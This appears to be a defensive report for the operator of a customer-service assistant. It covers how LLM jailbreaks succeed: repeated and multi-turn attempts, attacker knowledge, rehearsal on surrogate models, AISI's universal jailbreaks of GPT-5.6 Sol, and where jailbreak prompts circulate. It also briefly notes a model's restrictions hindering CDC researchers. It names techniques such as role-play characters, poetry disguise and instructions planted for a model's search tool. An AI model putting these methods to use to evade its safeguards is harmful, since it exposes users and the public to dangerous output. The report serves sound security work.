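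### How the number of attempts changes the odds

Suppose that each attempt has a 2% chance of success and that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. The chance that 50 in a row fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

A small chance per message becomes better than even odds for anyone willing to spend an afternoon on it.

Now suppose that the operator bans some of the accounts that make failed attempts, so that each failure has a 5% chance of ending in a ban. Each attempt then has a 2% chance of success, a 4.9% chance of a ban (0.98 × 0.05) and a 93.1% chance of failing without a ban. The attacker reaches the next attempt only in the last case, so the chance of success within 50 attempts is

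0.02 × (1 + 0.931 + 0.931² + … + 0.931⁴⁹) ≈ 28%.

Removing the limit of 50 raises this only to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.049), or about 29%. An account lasts about 14 messages on average before the attacker succeeds or the account is banned, so few attackers would get near the limit.

An attacker who can open another account after each ban can undo most of this. Three accounts give a 64% chance of success, the same as 50 attempts with no bans, and five accounts give 82%. A ban therefore sets an attacker back by about as much as it takes to open a new account. If registering requires only a fresh email address, that is almost nothing. A payment card or a toll account linked to a real vehicle is harder to replace. If an assistant talks to visitors who haven't logged in, there is no account to ban.

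The assumption of independence is the weakest part of this calculation, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) shows how wrong it can be. As a baseline for their attack tests, Luo and Han sent models 100 harmful requests in plain words, repeated each request several times, and counted it as answered if any attempt worked. With five attempts per request, GPT-4o answered 7% of them. If every request had the same independent chance on each attempt, that share would have reached 69% by 80 attempts, but it reached only 11%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 5% to 9% over the same range.

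The likely reason is that some requests succeed far more often than others. A 2% success rate could mean that every request has a 2% chance on each attempt, or that two requests in 100 always work and the other 98 never do. In the second case, 50 attempts are no better than one. GPT-4o's results are much closer to the second case. It probably answers a few requests quite often and refuses most of the others nearly every time, so repetition changes the outcome only for a few borderline requests.

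Changing a prompt can help an attacker far more than repeating it. Within 36 attempts, the strongest technique for disguising a request as another kind of task succeeded on 98% of the requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4, while plain repetition succeeded on 8% and 6%. But a change can also lower the success rate. The well-known prompts that ask a model to play an unrestricted character succeeded on none of the requests with GPT-4o in five attempts, while asking plainly succeeded on 7%. Luo and Han suggest that newer models have learned to recognise these characters.

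In a trial-and-error loop, each attempt depends on earlier ones because the attacker uses the last reply to revise the prompt. The chance of success may rise as the attacker learns what works, or fall as the attacker runs out of good ideas or the operator starts to pay attention.

A published attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were allowed. In the worked example above, the same attack scores 2% when averaged over all attempts, as Unit 42 did, and 64% when a single success is enough, as Serpa and colleagues counted it. Luo and Han also count any success, but they fix the total number of messages for each group of attacks. An attack with many variants gets fewer repetitions of each, so extra tries don't inflate its success rate.

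### One message or a conversation

An attacker in a chat can spread an attack over several messages by asking for the parts of an answer separately, establishing a role before making the request, or rephrasing the request after a refusal. Earlier messages usually remain part of the input, so they can influence what the model does next.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports Cisco's comparison of single-message and conversational attacks on 15 proprietary models. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in total. The conversation test used 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models, and the attacker could adapt after each answer. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% in conversations.

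| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 looks almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single messages, but it failed more than twice as often in conversation. In Cisco's 2025 study of open models, attacks in conversation succeeded 25.86% to 92.78% of the time, two to ten times the rates for single messages, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

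All three of Amazon's Nova models failed more often on single messages than in conversations, and an attacker who found one prompt that worked would have no reason to keep talking. Chang therefore went too far in telling Help Net Security that single-message scores show how a model performs "in scenarios that attackers don't use" (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, 2026).

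The lower rates for conversations in the Nova results must come from which attacks the testers used in each part of the study. A conversation can't make an attacker weaker, because anyone in a chat can send the single prompt as their opening message. Luo and Han make the same point when they say that single-message techniques still apply in less restricted settings. An operator should plan with the higher of a model's two figures, because an attacker can choose the method.

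Cisco's public leaderboard instead weights the two tests equally, according to a company blog post by Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley. With that weighting, the May figures would give GPT-5.4 a resistance score of about 86%, in Cisco's "excellent" band, even though nearly a quarter of the conversational attacks on it succeeded.

The May study has several other limits:

- Conley and Chang tested models without a system prompt or an operator's filters. Sambamoorthy and colleagues add that some cloud providers apply filters that testers can't switch off, so a few results may partly reflect those.
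- The researchers chose the prompts partly because they had high success rates. The results compare models under pressure and do not estimate how often an ordinary attacker succeeds.
- The report doesn't say that both tests used the same forbidden requests, so part of any gap could come from the subject matter.
- A conversation contained 4.8 counted attacks on average. The share of conversations with at least one success could be higher than the published rate.
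- Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing evaluation process and did not check them again.

Results for individual subjects are even less reliable. Across all 15 models, attacks succeeded in 61.3% of attempts about murder but 3.7% of those about bomb threats. Each model faced roughly five attempts per subject, too few to tell which model is weak on which subject.

Attack success depended much more on the model than on the conversational strategy. Averaged across models, success rates ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart. Blocking one strategy probably adds little protection if the operator keeps a vulnerable model.

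### The biological-weapons test

Cisco also tested a much more dangerous subject, biological weapons, and the Wall Street Journal reported the results in July 2026. According to Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes*, the researchers got potentially dangerous answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions.

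The published accounts of this test are far less detailed than the May study and don't give a success rate, the number of conversations or the method for checking the answers. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* mentions success rates of 8% to 88% alongside the test, but these match the May study's range for conversations on all subjects, so they appear not to be rates for biological questions. The test is evidence that a persistent user can sometimes get such answers from these products, but it doesn't show how often.

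The same investigation found that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI improved the model in the summer of 2025. Experts who read some of the conversations judged parts of the answers dangerously accurate. The reports don't give the number of these people who used a jailbreak rather than simply asking. By 2024, OpenAI's tests had reportedly shown that long questioning could get increasingly dangerous biological guidance from ChatGPT.

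OpenAI banned the accounts involved but did not report them to US law enforcement, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. A ban at that stage stops further questions, but the user keeps the answers they already have. In the earlier calculation, a ban helps only if it comes before the first success. A late ban is still useful for most customer assistants, where a single bad answer does limited damage, but even one correct answer may be too many when the subject is a weapon that could kill many people.

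### What the operator can change

An operator can change most of the numbers in the worked example. The figures below keep its assumptions of one account and independent attempts.

| Change to the example | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 50 attempts, no bans | 64% |
| Ten attempts, no bans | 18% |
| 50 attempts, 5% chance of a ban after each failure | 28% |
| 50 attempts, 20% chance of a ban after each failure | 9% |
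| 50 attempts, no bans, chance of success cut to 0.2% | 10% |

Rate limits work well where honest users need few messages. A driver with a question about an invoice rarely needs 50, so Transurban could set a low limit on the assistant with little harm to customers. A low limit would not suit a company selling a research assistant, because its customers need many messages. A daily limit only slows an attacker who is willing to come back the next day, and an attacker can easily avoid a limit for each account if accounts are free.

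An attacker learns less from each attempt if the software uses the same words and roughly the same delay for every refusal, because they can't easily tell whether the guardrail or the model blocked the request, or what to change. Honest customers don't learn why they were refused either, but a customer-service operator can help by offering to connect them to a person. The software can also hold back the whole answer until a check is complete, as Yin and colleagues do. This prevents an attacker from reading the start of a forbidden reply, but customers wait longer for the first words.

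Reviewing whole conversations matters because an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. A guardrail that checks one message at a time may never process the whole request. Yin and colleagues' guardrail analyses the incoming prompt, and it reduced the success rate of one standard set of jailbreaks from 29.3% to 10.0%. Luo and Han also tested combined defences only on single messages. Neither result shows how these defences would perform against the conversations in Cisco's study.

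Account monitoring lets an operator act on a pattern that no single message reveals, such as a long run of refusals on one subject. But guardrails also block innocent messages. Yin and colleagues' guardrail wrongly blocked 2.2% of ordinary requests in one test. If such errors were independent, a customer who sent 20 ordinary messages would have about a 36% chance of at least one block. An operator that banned people after a single block would soon lose many honest customers, so it makes more sense to wait for several blocks and then have a person review the conversation.

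Stricter rules hinder legitimate work on dangerous subjects too. Digital Trends reports that Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. A toll company's assistant can refuse all questions about pathogens without inconveniencing anyone, which gives the operator of such a narrow assistant an advantage over the company that supplies its model.

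In 2025 Cisco advised developers to write a strong system prompt that users can't override and to monitor "worst-case operating conditions", according to IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025). After the May study, Cisco's researchers concluded that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn attacks* (2026). By this they meant guardrails, monitoring and rules within the application. Cisco sells such a product, and the May study tested models without these protections, so it shows why an operator might want them but doesn't measure how well they work.

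The study contains evidence for one cheaper measure, turning on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. The conversation success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.3% with this mode off and 43.5% with it on. Conley and Chang found no public benchmark or provider document that mentioned such an effect, so an operator would have to test for it in its own settings.

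## What an attacker gains by knowing more about the system

An attacker learns about the software from its replies during the trial-and-error loop, but most attackers know something about it before they start. For example, iTnews has reported that Lex runs on Claude, and the Linkt help pages it answers from are public. Security researchers call an attacker with partial inside knowledge "grey-box", but they disagree about which knowledge qualifies, so two studies of grey-box attacks may cover attackers who know very different things.

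### What the labels mean

"White-box" is the clearest label. *TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives its white-box attacker all of the model's weights. The attacker can use them to calculate gradients, which show how small changes to a prompt would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output.

"Grey-box" has at least three meanings. In the DecipherGuard paper, Yang and colleagues use it for an attacker who has read the technical documentation or knows which model the software uses. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, use it for an attacker who sees the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, or word fragment, which some services return with the text. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), "grey box access" means seeing the guardrail's reasoning, its verdicts and the exact wording of the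 policy it enforces.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "black-box". Wang and colleagues' black-box attacker receives the probabilities of the most likely tokens (up to 20 through OpenAI's API), while the one in Tan and colleagues' threat model, described earlier, receives no probabilities.

| What the attacker has | Label | Who uses the label this way |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | Black-box | Yang and colleagues; Tan and colleagues |
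| Replies and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Black-box | Wang and colleagues |
| Token probabilities, but no gradients | Grey-box | Park and colleagues |
| Documentation, or the name of the model | Grey-box | Yang and colleagues |
| The guardrail's reasoning, verdicts and policy | Grey-box | OpenAI |
| The model's weights | White-box | Wang and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues classify the random search that did best in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison as black-box because it needs no gradients, while Park and colleagues classify it as grey-box because it uses token probabilities. If a supplier tells Transurban that a guardrail "withstands grey-box attacks", the attacker could therefore be someone who has read a brochure about the guardrail or someone who can see its reasoning for each decision.

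### Six things worth listing separately

An operator can avoid the problem by listing what the attacker knows. Six items cover most of what matters for an assistant like Lex.

| Item | How an outsider might get it | What it saves the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Press reports, conference talks, supplier announcements | Attacks that this model is known to resist |
| System prompt | Extraction through the chat, or a leak | Guessing the operator's rules |
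| Guardrail and its rules | Published code, or a commercial filter that anyone can rent | Working out from refusals what it detects |
| Retrieved documents | Public help pages, or a customer login | Guessing what text will surround the prompt |
| Token probabilities | Some programming interfaces return them | Many repeated messages to compare two prompts |
| Weights | Download, if the developer publishes them; otherwise theft | Most attempts on the live product |

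The evidence for these savings is uneven. Cisco's study of proprietary models gives indirect evidence that knowing the model family helps. Single messages worked better against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and conversations worked better against GPT-5.4, so an attacker who knows the model can start with the better method. An attacker who doesn't know it would have to try both, which is a small disadvantage on a site that tolerates failed attempts and a larger one on a site that bans users quickly.

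Knowing the guardrail can help an attacker far more, as it did when Boreiko and colleagues adapted the random search to their filter. Few guardrail tests include attackers with this knowledge. Yang and colleagues ran more than 22,000 prompts against DecipherGuard, which undoes some common disguises and passes the result to a retrained version of LlamaGuard, Meta's openly available guardrail. DecipherGuard blocked 92.09% of jailbreak prompts, against 57.65% for LlamaGuard alone. But the ten attack techniques all came from earlier work, so the test didn't measure how well DecipherGuard blocks attacks designed to defeat it. The team has since published its code, from which an attacker can learn exactly which disguises the guardrail can undo.

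Token probabilities help an attacker because a refusal alone reveals little about how close a prompt came to working. Suppose one prompt works 2% of the time and a variant works 3%. An attacker who sees only success or failure needs about 3,800 messages for each prompt to tell them apart reliably (using a standard two-sided test at the 5% level that detects the difference 80% of the time). An attacker who sees probabilities may need only one message for each, because the probability of compliance can rise while the visible reply remains the same refusal. The advantage is smaller in practice because token probabilities mostly describe how an answer begins, and Wang and colleagues warn that attacks tuned to the opening words can produce an agreeable start followed by irrelevant text. An ordinary customer chat doesn't show probabilities, and an operator who builds a programming interface can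 leave them out.

The gain from knowing the retrieved documents is hard to quantify. Park and colleagues count all earlier instructions and conversation as part of the model's "operational state", but they varied only the system prompt. Lex's help pages are public in any case, so Transurban loses nothing by assuming attackers have read them.

### Practising on a copy

Some products look like black boxes but contain a model that anyone can download. An attacker who learns that a company's help chat uses an open-weight model can run the same model at home, with no message limits, no bans and no record of failed attempts on the company's servers. They try a prompt on the live product only after it works on the copy. Researchers call the copy a surrogate, and they say a prompt transfers if it also works on the real target.

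The transfer rate T can be written as a conditional probability:

T = Pr(the prompt works on the target | it worked on the surrogate).

If prompts succeed or fail independently, each with probability T, an attacker who sends k rehearsed prompts has a 1 − (1 − T)^k chance of at least one success. With T at 30%, five prompts give an 83% chance. An attacker who has not rehearsed and has a 2% chance per attempt gets only 10% from five messages. A strict message limit therefore protects much less against an attacker who can rehearse. The 83% figure is somewhat high, since five prompts from the same rehearsal probably resemble each other and tend to fail together.

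Even a perfect copy of the model lacks the operator's system prompt and guardrails. Park and colleagues measured how much the system prompt alone affects the attack success rate, which they write as ASR(m, a, s), where m is the model, a the attack and s the operational state. Most studies fix s at the default, with no system prompt. Park and colleagues kept m and a fixed and changed s.

The researchers tested three known attacks on seven open models from 2023 and 2024. They prepared each jailbreak prompt against a model with no system prompt, then sent the same text to that model under five different system prompts. Each system prompt gave the model a personality trait, such as conscientiousness, and contained nothing about safety. Harmful requests without a jailbreak always failed, with or without a system prompt. With a jailbreak, at least one of the five system prompts raised the success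 rate above the rate with no system prompt in 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack.

The largest rise was for the random search against Llama 2 7B, from 2% to 58% under the conscientious personality. The same personality added only 4 percentage points to a second attack on that model and nothing to a third. System prompts can also protect a model. AutoDAN succeeded on 54% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B by default, but on only 2% under one of the personalities. Another test used 15 role descriptions that users had shared, and the success rate fell by as much as 10 points or rose by as much as 50 from a default of 14%.

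In these extreme cases, rehearsal would have misled an attacker. In the Llama 3.1 case, 54% of the prompts worked in rehearsal and at most 2% worked under the new system prompt, so T was at most 2/54, or about 4%. In the Llama 2 case, only 2% had worked in rehearsal, so at least 56 of the 58 percentage points on the target came from prompts that had failed in rehearsal. An attacker who kept only the prompts that worked in rehearsal would have discarded nearly all the prompts that worked on the target.

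The best reason for an attacker to steal a system prompt that contains no secrets is to test attack prompts on a model that uses it and keep the ones that work. Park and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to each system prompt, so an attacker who had the system prompt might do better. The models in their study are small and now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to changes in the system prompt.

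An attacker who has the weights may gain more from free, private and unlimited attempts than from gradients. Wang and colleagues report that many gradient-based attacks succeed on fewer than half the requests in a standard test against Llama 2 models, and the strongest attack in Boreiko and colleagues' comparison used no gradients. Somebody who only wants forbidden text has little need to attack the product, since they can retrain their own copy until it stops refusing. Transferring an attack from the copy to the product matters most when the product offers something the copy lacks, such as customer records or the power to send a parcel.

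An attacker can't download Claude, but they can pay for access to it and practise on an imitation of Lex. They could give Claude the Linkt help pages and a guess at the system prompt, then put Amazon's commercial guardrails in front. Anthropic or Amazon might notice the attempts, but Transurban would not. The imitation's guardrail settings and system prompt wording would still differ from Lex's, which is a reason to keep Lex's private.

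Some newer safeguards are harder for attackers to imitate. For the two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes and can stop a harmful answer partway. Activity patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each one. An attacker practising on another company's open model doesn't encounter a similar safeguard.

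### The UK government's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In the best-known recent test by informed attackers, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when it launched in July 2026. A universal jailbreak is a single exploit that works for most forbidden requests in a domain. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, that the team had spent two years on such attacks with most of the leading AI companies.

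OpenAI and AISI worked in rounds, with AISI reporting the jailbreaks it found and OpenAI changing the safeguards before AISI tried again. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests, often within hours. Some kept working through long agentic tasks in which the model searched for software flaws and developed ways to exploit them. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its ability on public hacking benchmarks. According to OpenAI, AISI expects more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

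This account of AISI's part in the safeguard test comes from OpenAI's own document. In late October 2026, AISI's blog listed no post on the test, though it had one on the hacking abilities of the previous model, GPT-5.5.

OpenAI replies that AISI had information "that would not be accessible to real-world attackers", and says it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* reports that OpenAI said it had addressed the problem before the public release. That is a broader claim than the one in the system card, which covers only the jailbreaks AISI had reported and does not rule out others.

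The extra information fits closely with what an ordinary attacker lacks:

- The exact policy wording showed the testers where the line was, without any need to probe for it.
- Live verdicts from the classifiers told them whether a guardrail had caught a given attempt.
- The reasoning of the safety monitor, a model that judges the main model's output, told them why.

An ordinary user has to guess all this from refusals and other hints. When the new classifiers suspect harmful content, the answer pauses on the screen while a second check runs, and ChatGPT offers to retry some blocked prompts on a less capable model. Outsiders can therefore sometimes infer a verdict, though OpenAI is right that they don't see it directly.

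It is much harder to say how much of AISI's speed came from the access. OpenAI clearly thinks the access helps. It gave similar access to four private testing organisations and wrote that this let them probe weak points "far more systematically" than the ordinary product would have allowed. In an account of earlier biosecurity tests, OpenAI also says AISI's team used insights into the system's design to create attacks. But nobody has published results for the same testers without the access. AISI's staff are also unusually skilled, and a novice with the same inside information might have found nothing. In February 2026, AISI's staff published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

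OpenAI's own automated search doesn't settle the question either. The company used more than 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, then tested its best universal jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack first succeeded on 10.0% and, after further fixes, on none. OpenAI has full knowledge of its system and used far more computing, yet its result looks weaker than what AISI's people achieved in hours. The two efforts can't be ranked, because the system card gives no success rate for AISI's jailbreaks on the same tasks. Still, the comparison suggests that an automated search that finds no working jailbreak is poor evidence that skilled people will fail.

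A useful experiment would give teams of similar skill different amounts of information. One team would have only the chat window, a second would also have the policy wording, and a third would have both plus the live verdicts. Counting the messages each team needed for its first universal jailbreak would show how much each addition helped. The existing test establishes that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had serious weaknesses before launch, but how long an outsider would take to find them is unknown.

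OpenAI's reply is also limited because, although inside information helps someone discover a jailbreak, other people can often use the jailbreak without knowing why it works. If a tester, an employee or a lucky outsider leaked a working prompt, the recipient would need only an account. OpenAI can block a prompt it knows about, so the speed of its response matters.

Outsiders also struggle to check the fixes. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, then could not verify the safeguards in their final configuration. OpenAI said its other outside testers had confirmed them. Future models may get less outside scrutiny. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that reports in September suggested neither company would give AISI its new models to test.

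### Designing for an attacker who knows everything

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained a full description of it. Only the key had to remain secret, and its users should be able to change it easily. This idea, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is now standard in cryptography. An operator who applied it to LLM-based software would assume that attackers know the model, the system prompt, the guardrail and its settings, and everything else except passwords and similar secrets.

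There is a good case for assuming that an attacker has full knowledge of the system. Details tend to get out through a manager's talk, a published paper or a persuasive conversation like those in Serpa and colleagues' tests, and an operator usually cannot tell who has learned what. Assuming full knowledge also reveals any defence that works only while attackers don't know about it, before a customer finds the weakness.

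The difficulty is that a guardrail has no key. Yang and colleagues define a guardrail as a function f that labels each prompt p safe or unsafe. Its weaknesses are the unsafe prompts that it labels safe:

W = {p : p is unsafe and f(p) = safe}.

When someone steals the key to a sound cipher, the users can shut the thief out by choosing another. When someone finds a prompt in W, the operator can block it or retrain the guardrail, but a great many other prompts remain in W, and retraining may add new ones. AISI succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol again after each round of fixes, as one would expect if W is large. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. The system card warns that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model.

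Every guardrail on the market would therefore fail a strict application of Kerckhoffs's principle, so the principle applied that way doesn't help an operator choose between products. It would also ignore a real benefit of secrecy, which is delay. In the earlier example with a 5% chance of a ban after each failure, an attacker with one account and a 2% chance per attempt eventually succeeds 29% of the time. If not knowing how the guardrail works cuts the chance per attempt to 0.5%, the overall success rate falls to 9%. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can replace banned accounts, since an attacker with ten accounts and a 0.5% chance per attempt still succeeds 62% of the time. Secrecy works best where accounts are hard to get and somebody is watching for failures.

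An operator could try to use the system prompt like a cipher key by changing it every week. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this would sometimes stop an attacker's best prompt from working, as it did for AutoDAN on Llama 3.1. But at least one harmless-looking system prompt made the system more vulnerable in most of their combinations. Unlike a new cipher key, a new system prompt could be much weaker than the one it replaces, so the operator would have to test each one before using it.

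OpenAI publishes the general design of its monitors and some of their error rates, shows selected testers much more, and withholds details that might help attackers. This brings some of the benefit of informed criticism without giving everyone the policy wording. But outsiders have to trust the company's account of much of the result, particularly if AISI loses access.

For Transurban, the right assumption about what an attacker knows depends on what a jailbreak could reach. Where the assistant can look up an account or order a toll tag, the company can apply Kerckhoffs's principle in full. Ordinary code can take the customer's identity from the login and refuse any request about another account, whatever the model writes. Reading the system prompt and every guardrail rule doesn't help an attacker get a stranger's travel history, because the check depends on a login they don't have. A password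 or access code should never be in the system prompt, because its secrecy would then depend on the model's behaviour.

No comparable check exists for forbidden text, since deciding whether an answer is harmful is the guardrail's job. To estimate how much secrecy protects this particular assistant, the company could hire two groups of testers, give both the chat window, and give only one the system prompt and guardrail settings. If the informed group breaks the assistant in an afternoon and the other fails for a month, keeping the settings private delays attackers, and the company should plan for a leak. If both succeed in an afternoon, hiding the settings adds very little protection.

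## Where attackers get their prompts

An attacker does not need to understand a system well if someone else has already written a prompt that works on it. In the DecipherGuard threat model, attackers often take prompts from open-source repositories and forums. Prompt-sharing websites and paid channels also supply them. These sources require different levels of skill.

Many jailbreak prompts have two parts. The exploit is the reusable text that gets around the restrictions, and the payload is the forbidden request that the attacker inserts into it. People mostly share exploits, because one exploit can serve many people who want different things.

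### Four sources

| Source | What it supplies | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums and chat servers, such as Reddit and Discord | Finished prompts, comments on whether they still work, help with improving them | Copy, paste and try several |
| Prompt-sharing websites, such as FlowGPT | Finished prompts sorted by tag, sometimes packaged with a model | Search and click |
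| Code repositories and research datasets | Collections of prompts, descriptions of techniques, attack software | Anything from copying text to running code |
| Private or paid channels | Unpublished prompts, access to accounts, complete services | Find the group or seller, and usually pay |

A finished prompt takes the least work to use, whereas a reader who learns a technique still has to turn it into a prompt. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from May 2026, reports that researchers in Italy found they could get past the restrictions of 31 AI systems by phrasing requests as poetry. To use this technique, an attacker has to write a poem that hides the request from a guardrail but leaves it clear to the model.

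When an attacker uses a tool, its programmer has already done the difficult part. The same article describes Heretic, which strips the safety training out of models whose weights are public. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that this had been very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone." Heretic doesn't work against Lex, because Transurban's customers can't modify Claude.

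Even a ready-made prompt may fail against Lex, because most public prompts target general chatbots that lack Lex's system prompt and guardrails. Someone who can only copy and paste can then do little except try another prompt.

One case from The Stack doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who keeps a public collection of jailbreaks on GitHub, claimed to have jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max with an 11-word message. By Pliny's account, the model's search tool found instructions Pliny had planted online months earlier, and the model then produced obscene song lyrics. If that is right, the user's message did little more than direct the model to the exploit, and a guardrail that checks only that message would have almost nothing to detect.

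### Reddit, Discord and the websites in 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of the public sources, though it is now three years old. It identified 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from DAN, the best-known early exploit, which tells ChatGPT to play a character free of its usual rules.

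| Platform | Sources | Prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Open datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |

The table doesn't show how common jailbreaks were on each platform. On r/ChatGPT, the largest of the three Reddit communities, the researchers collected only posts that users had labelled as jailbreaks, so every prompt from there counts as a jailbreak.

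They relied on the platform users' labels for most of the collection. To check them, three people separately classified 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones, and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is complete agreement). This shows that people can tell the two kinds apart, but not how often the platforms' users had labelled them correctly.

Of the 803 accounts that shared the jailbreaks, 632 (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues infer that most contributors were amateurs. This is plausible, since the comments under the posts were often about whether the prompt worked at all. But the researchers did not try to identify anyone, so a skilled person who used a new account for each post would also look like an amateur.

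The study found 28 accounts that kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average. These accounts were 3.5% of the total but contributed about 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection. The most active, a Discord account, shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted its methods from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. A threat model that covers only bored customers would leave out these people, whose prompts those customers may well be using.

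### How prompts spread, and why some did not

Shen and colleagues traced how prompts developed by counting the single-character edits needed to turn each prompt into every other. They linked pairs that were at least moderately similar and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts. The larger ones lasted 208 days, involved 24 accounts and reached seven of the 14 sources.

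Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. The researchers suggest that people pass on a prompt once others have confirmed that it works. An operator who watches only the websites therefore learns of a typical jailbreak about three weeks late.

Some groups tried to stop this spread. On Discord, people sharing a family of prompts that the researchers named "Anarchy" explicitly asked others not to post them on public platforms, to avoid detection. The request delayed the spread by months, but the prompts still reached the websites after 109 days and Reddit after 142 days. The study would have missed prompts from groups that kept them secret more successfully, so the true average delay is probably longer than 23 days.

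Discord servers are only partly private. Members join by invitation, but Shen and colleagues found the servers they studied through a public directory, by searching for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the 20 largest results. They would have missed a small server that was not listed there.

Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of new jailbreaks each month until September 2023, when prompt-sharing websites began to supply more than 75%. Two of the larger jailbreak families appeared only on FlowGPT. The researchers explain that people had started to use the forums more for promotion and to release jailbreaks already packaged with a model, as a kind of service that visitors can use without pasting the prompt.

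To test how well copied prompts worked, the researchers combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest families with 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the questions about illegal activities when they were asked plainly, 51.7% on average when they were sent with a shared prompt, and all of them when they were sent with the best prompt.

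Popular jailbreak prompts worked only slightly better than less popular ones. Across all 13 subjects, 129 prompts from the smaller families succeeded 64.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for prompts from the large families, and 16 of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time. A patient attacker could find highly effective prompts that few people had noticed, although OpenAI had blocked most of the tested prompts by November 2023.

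### What PrompTrend found in 2025

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) collected jailbreaks and similar attacks from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Software scanned Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums for 127 terms, and a language model was then used to identify posts that described a real weakness. This produced 352 candidates, of which 198 remained after unreadable files and near-duplicates were removed.

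They rewrote each item in 71 ways, for instance by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal, and sent every version to every model.

| First seen on | Items | Success rate | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 (43%) | 2.8% | Psychological pressure |
| Reddit | 62 (31%) | 2.1% | Role-play |
| GitHub | 36 (18%) | 1.3% | Technical disguise |
| Security forums | 15 (8%) | 1.7% | Mixed |

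These rates are far lower than those from 2023. Part of the drop is probably real, since the models were two years newer, but the studies also measured different things. The PrompTrend figures average over all 71 rewordings, some of which worked much better than others. Emotional appeals succeeded 4.9% of the time and a simple letter-substitution cipher 1.2%. An attacker wouldn't use all 71 equally, and the averages don't show how often an item worked in its original wording.

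The success rate also depends on what counts as success. Gasmi and colleagues classed 2.0% of all replies as successful jailbreaks, 52.9% as refusals and 44.9% as "neutral", meaning partly compliant or ambiguous. If only one in ten neutral replies contained something the attacker wanted, counting those as successes would raise the rate from 2.0% to about 6.5%.

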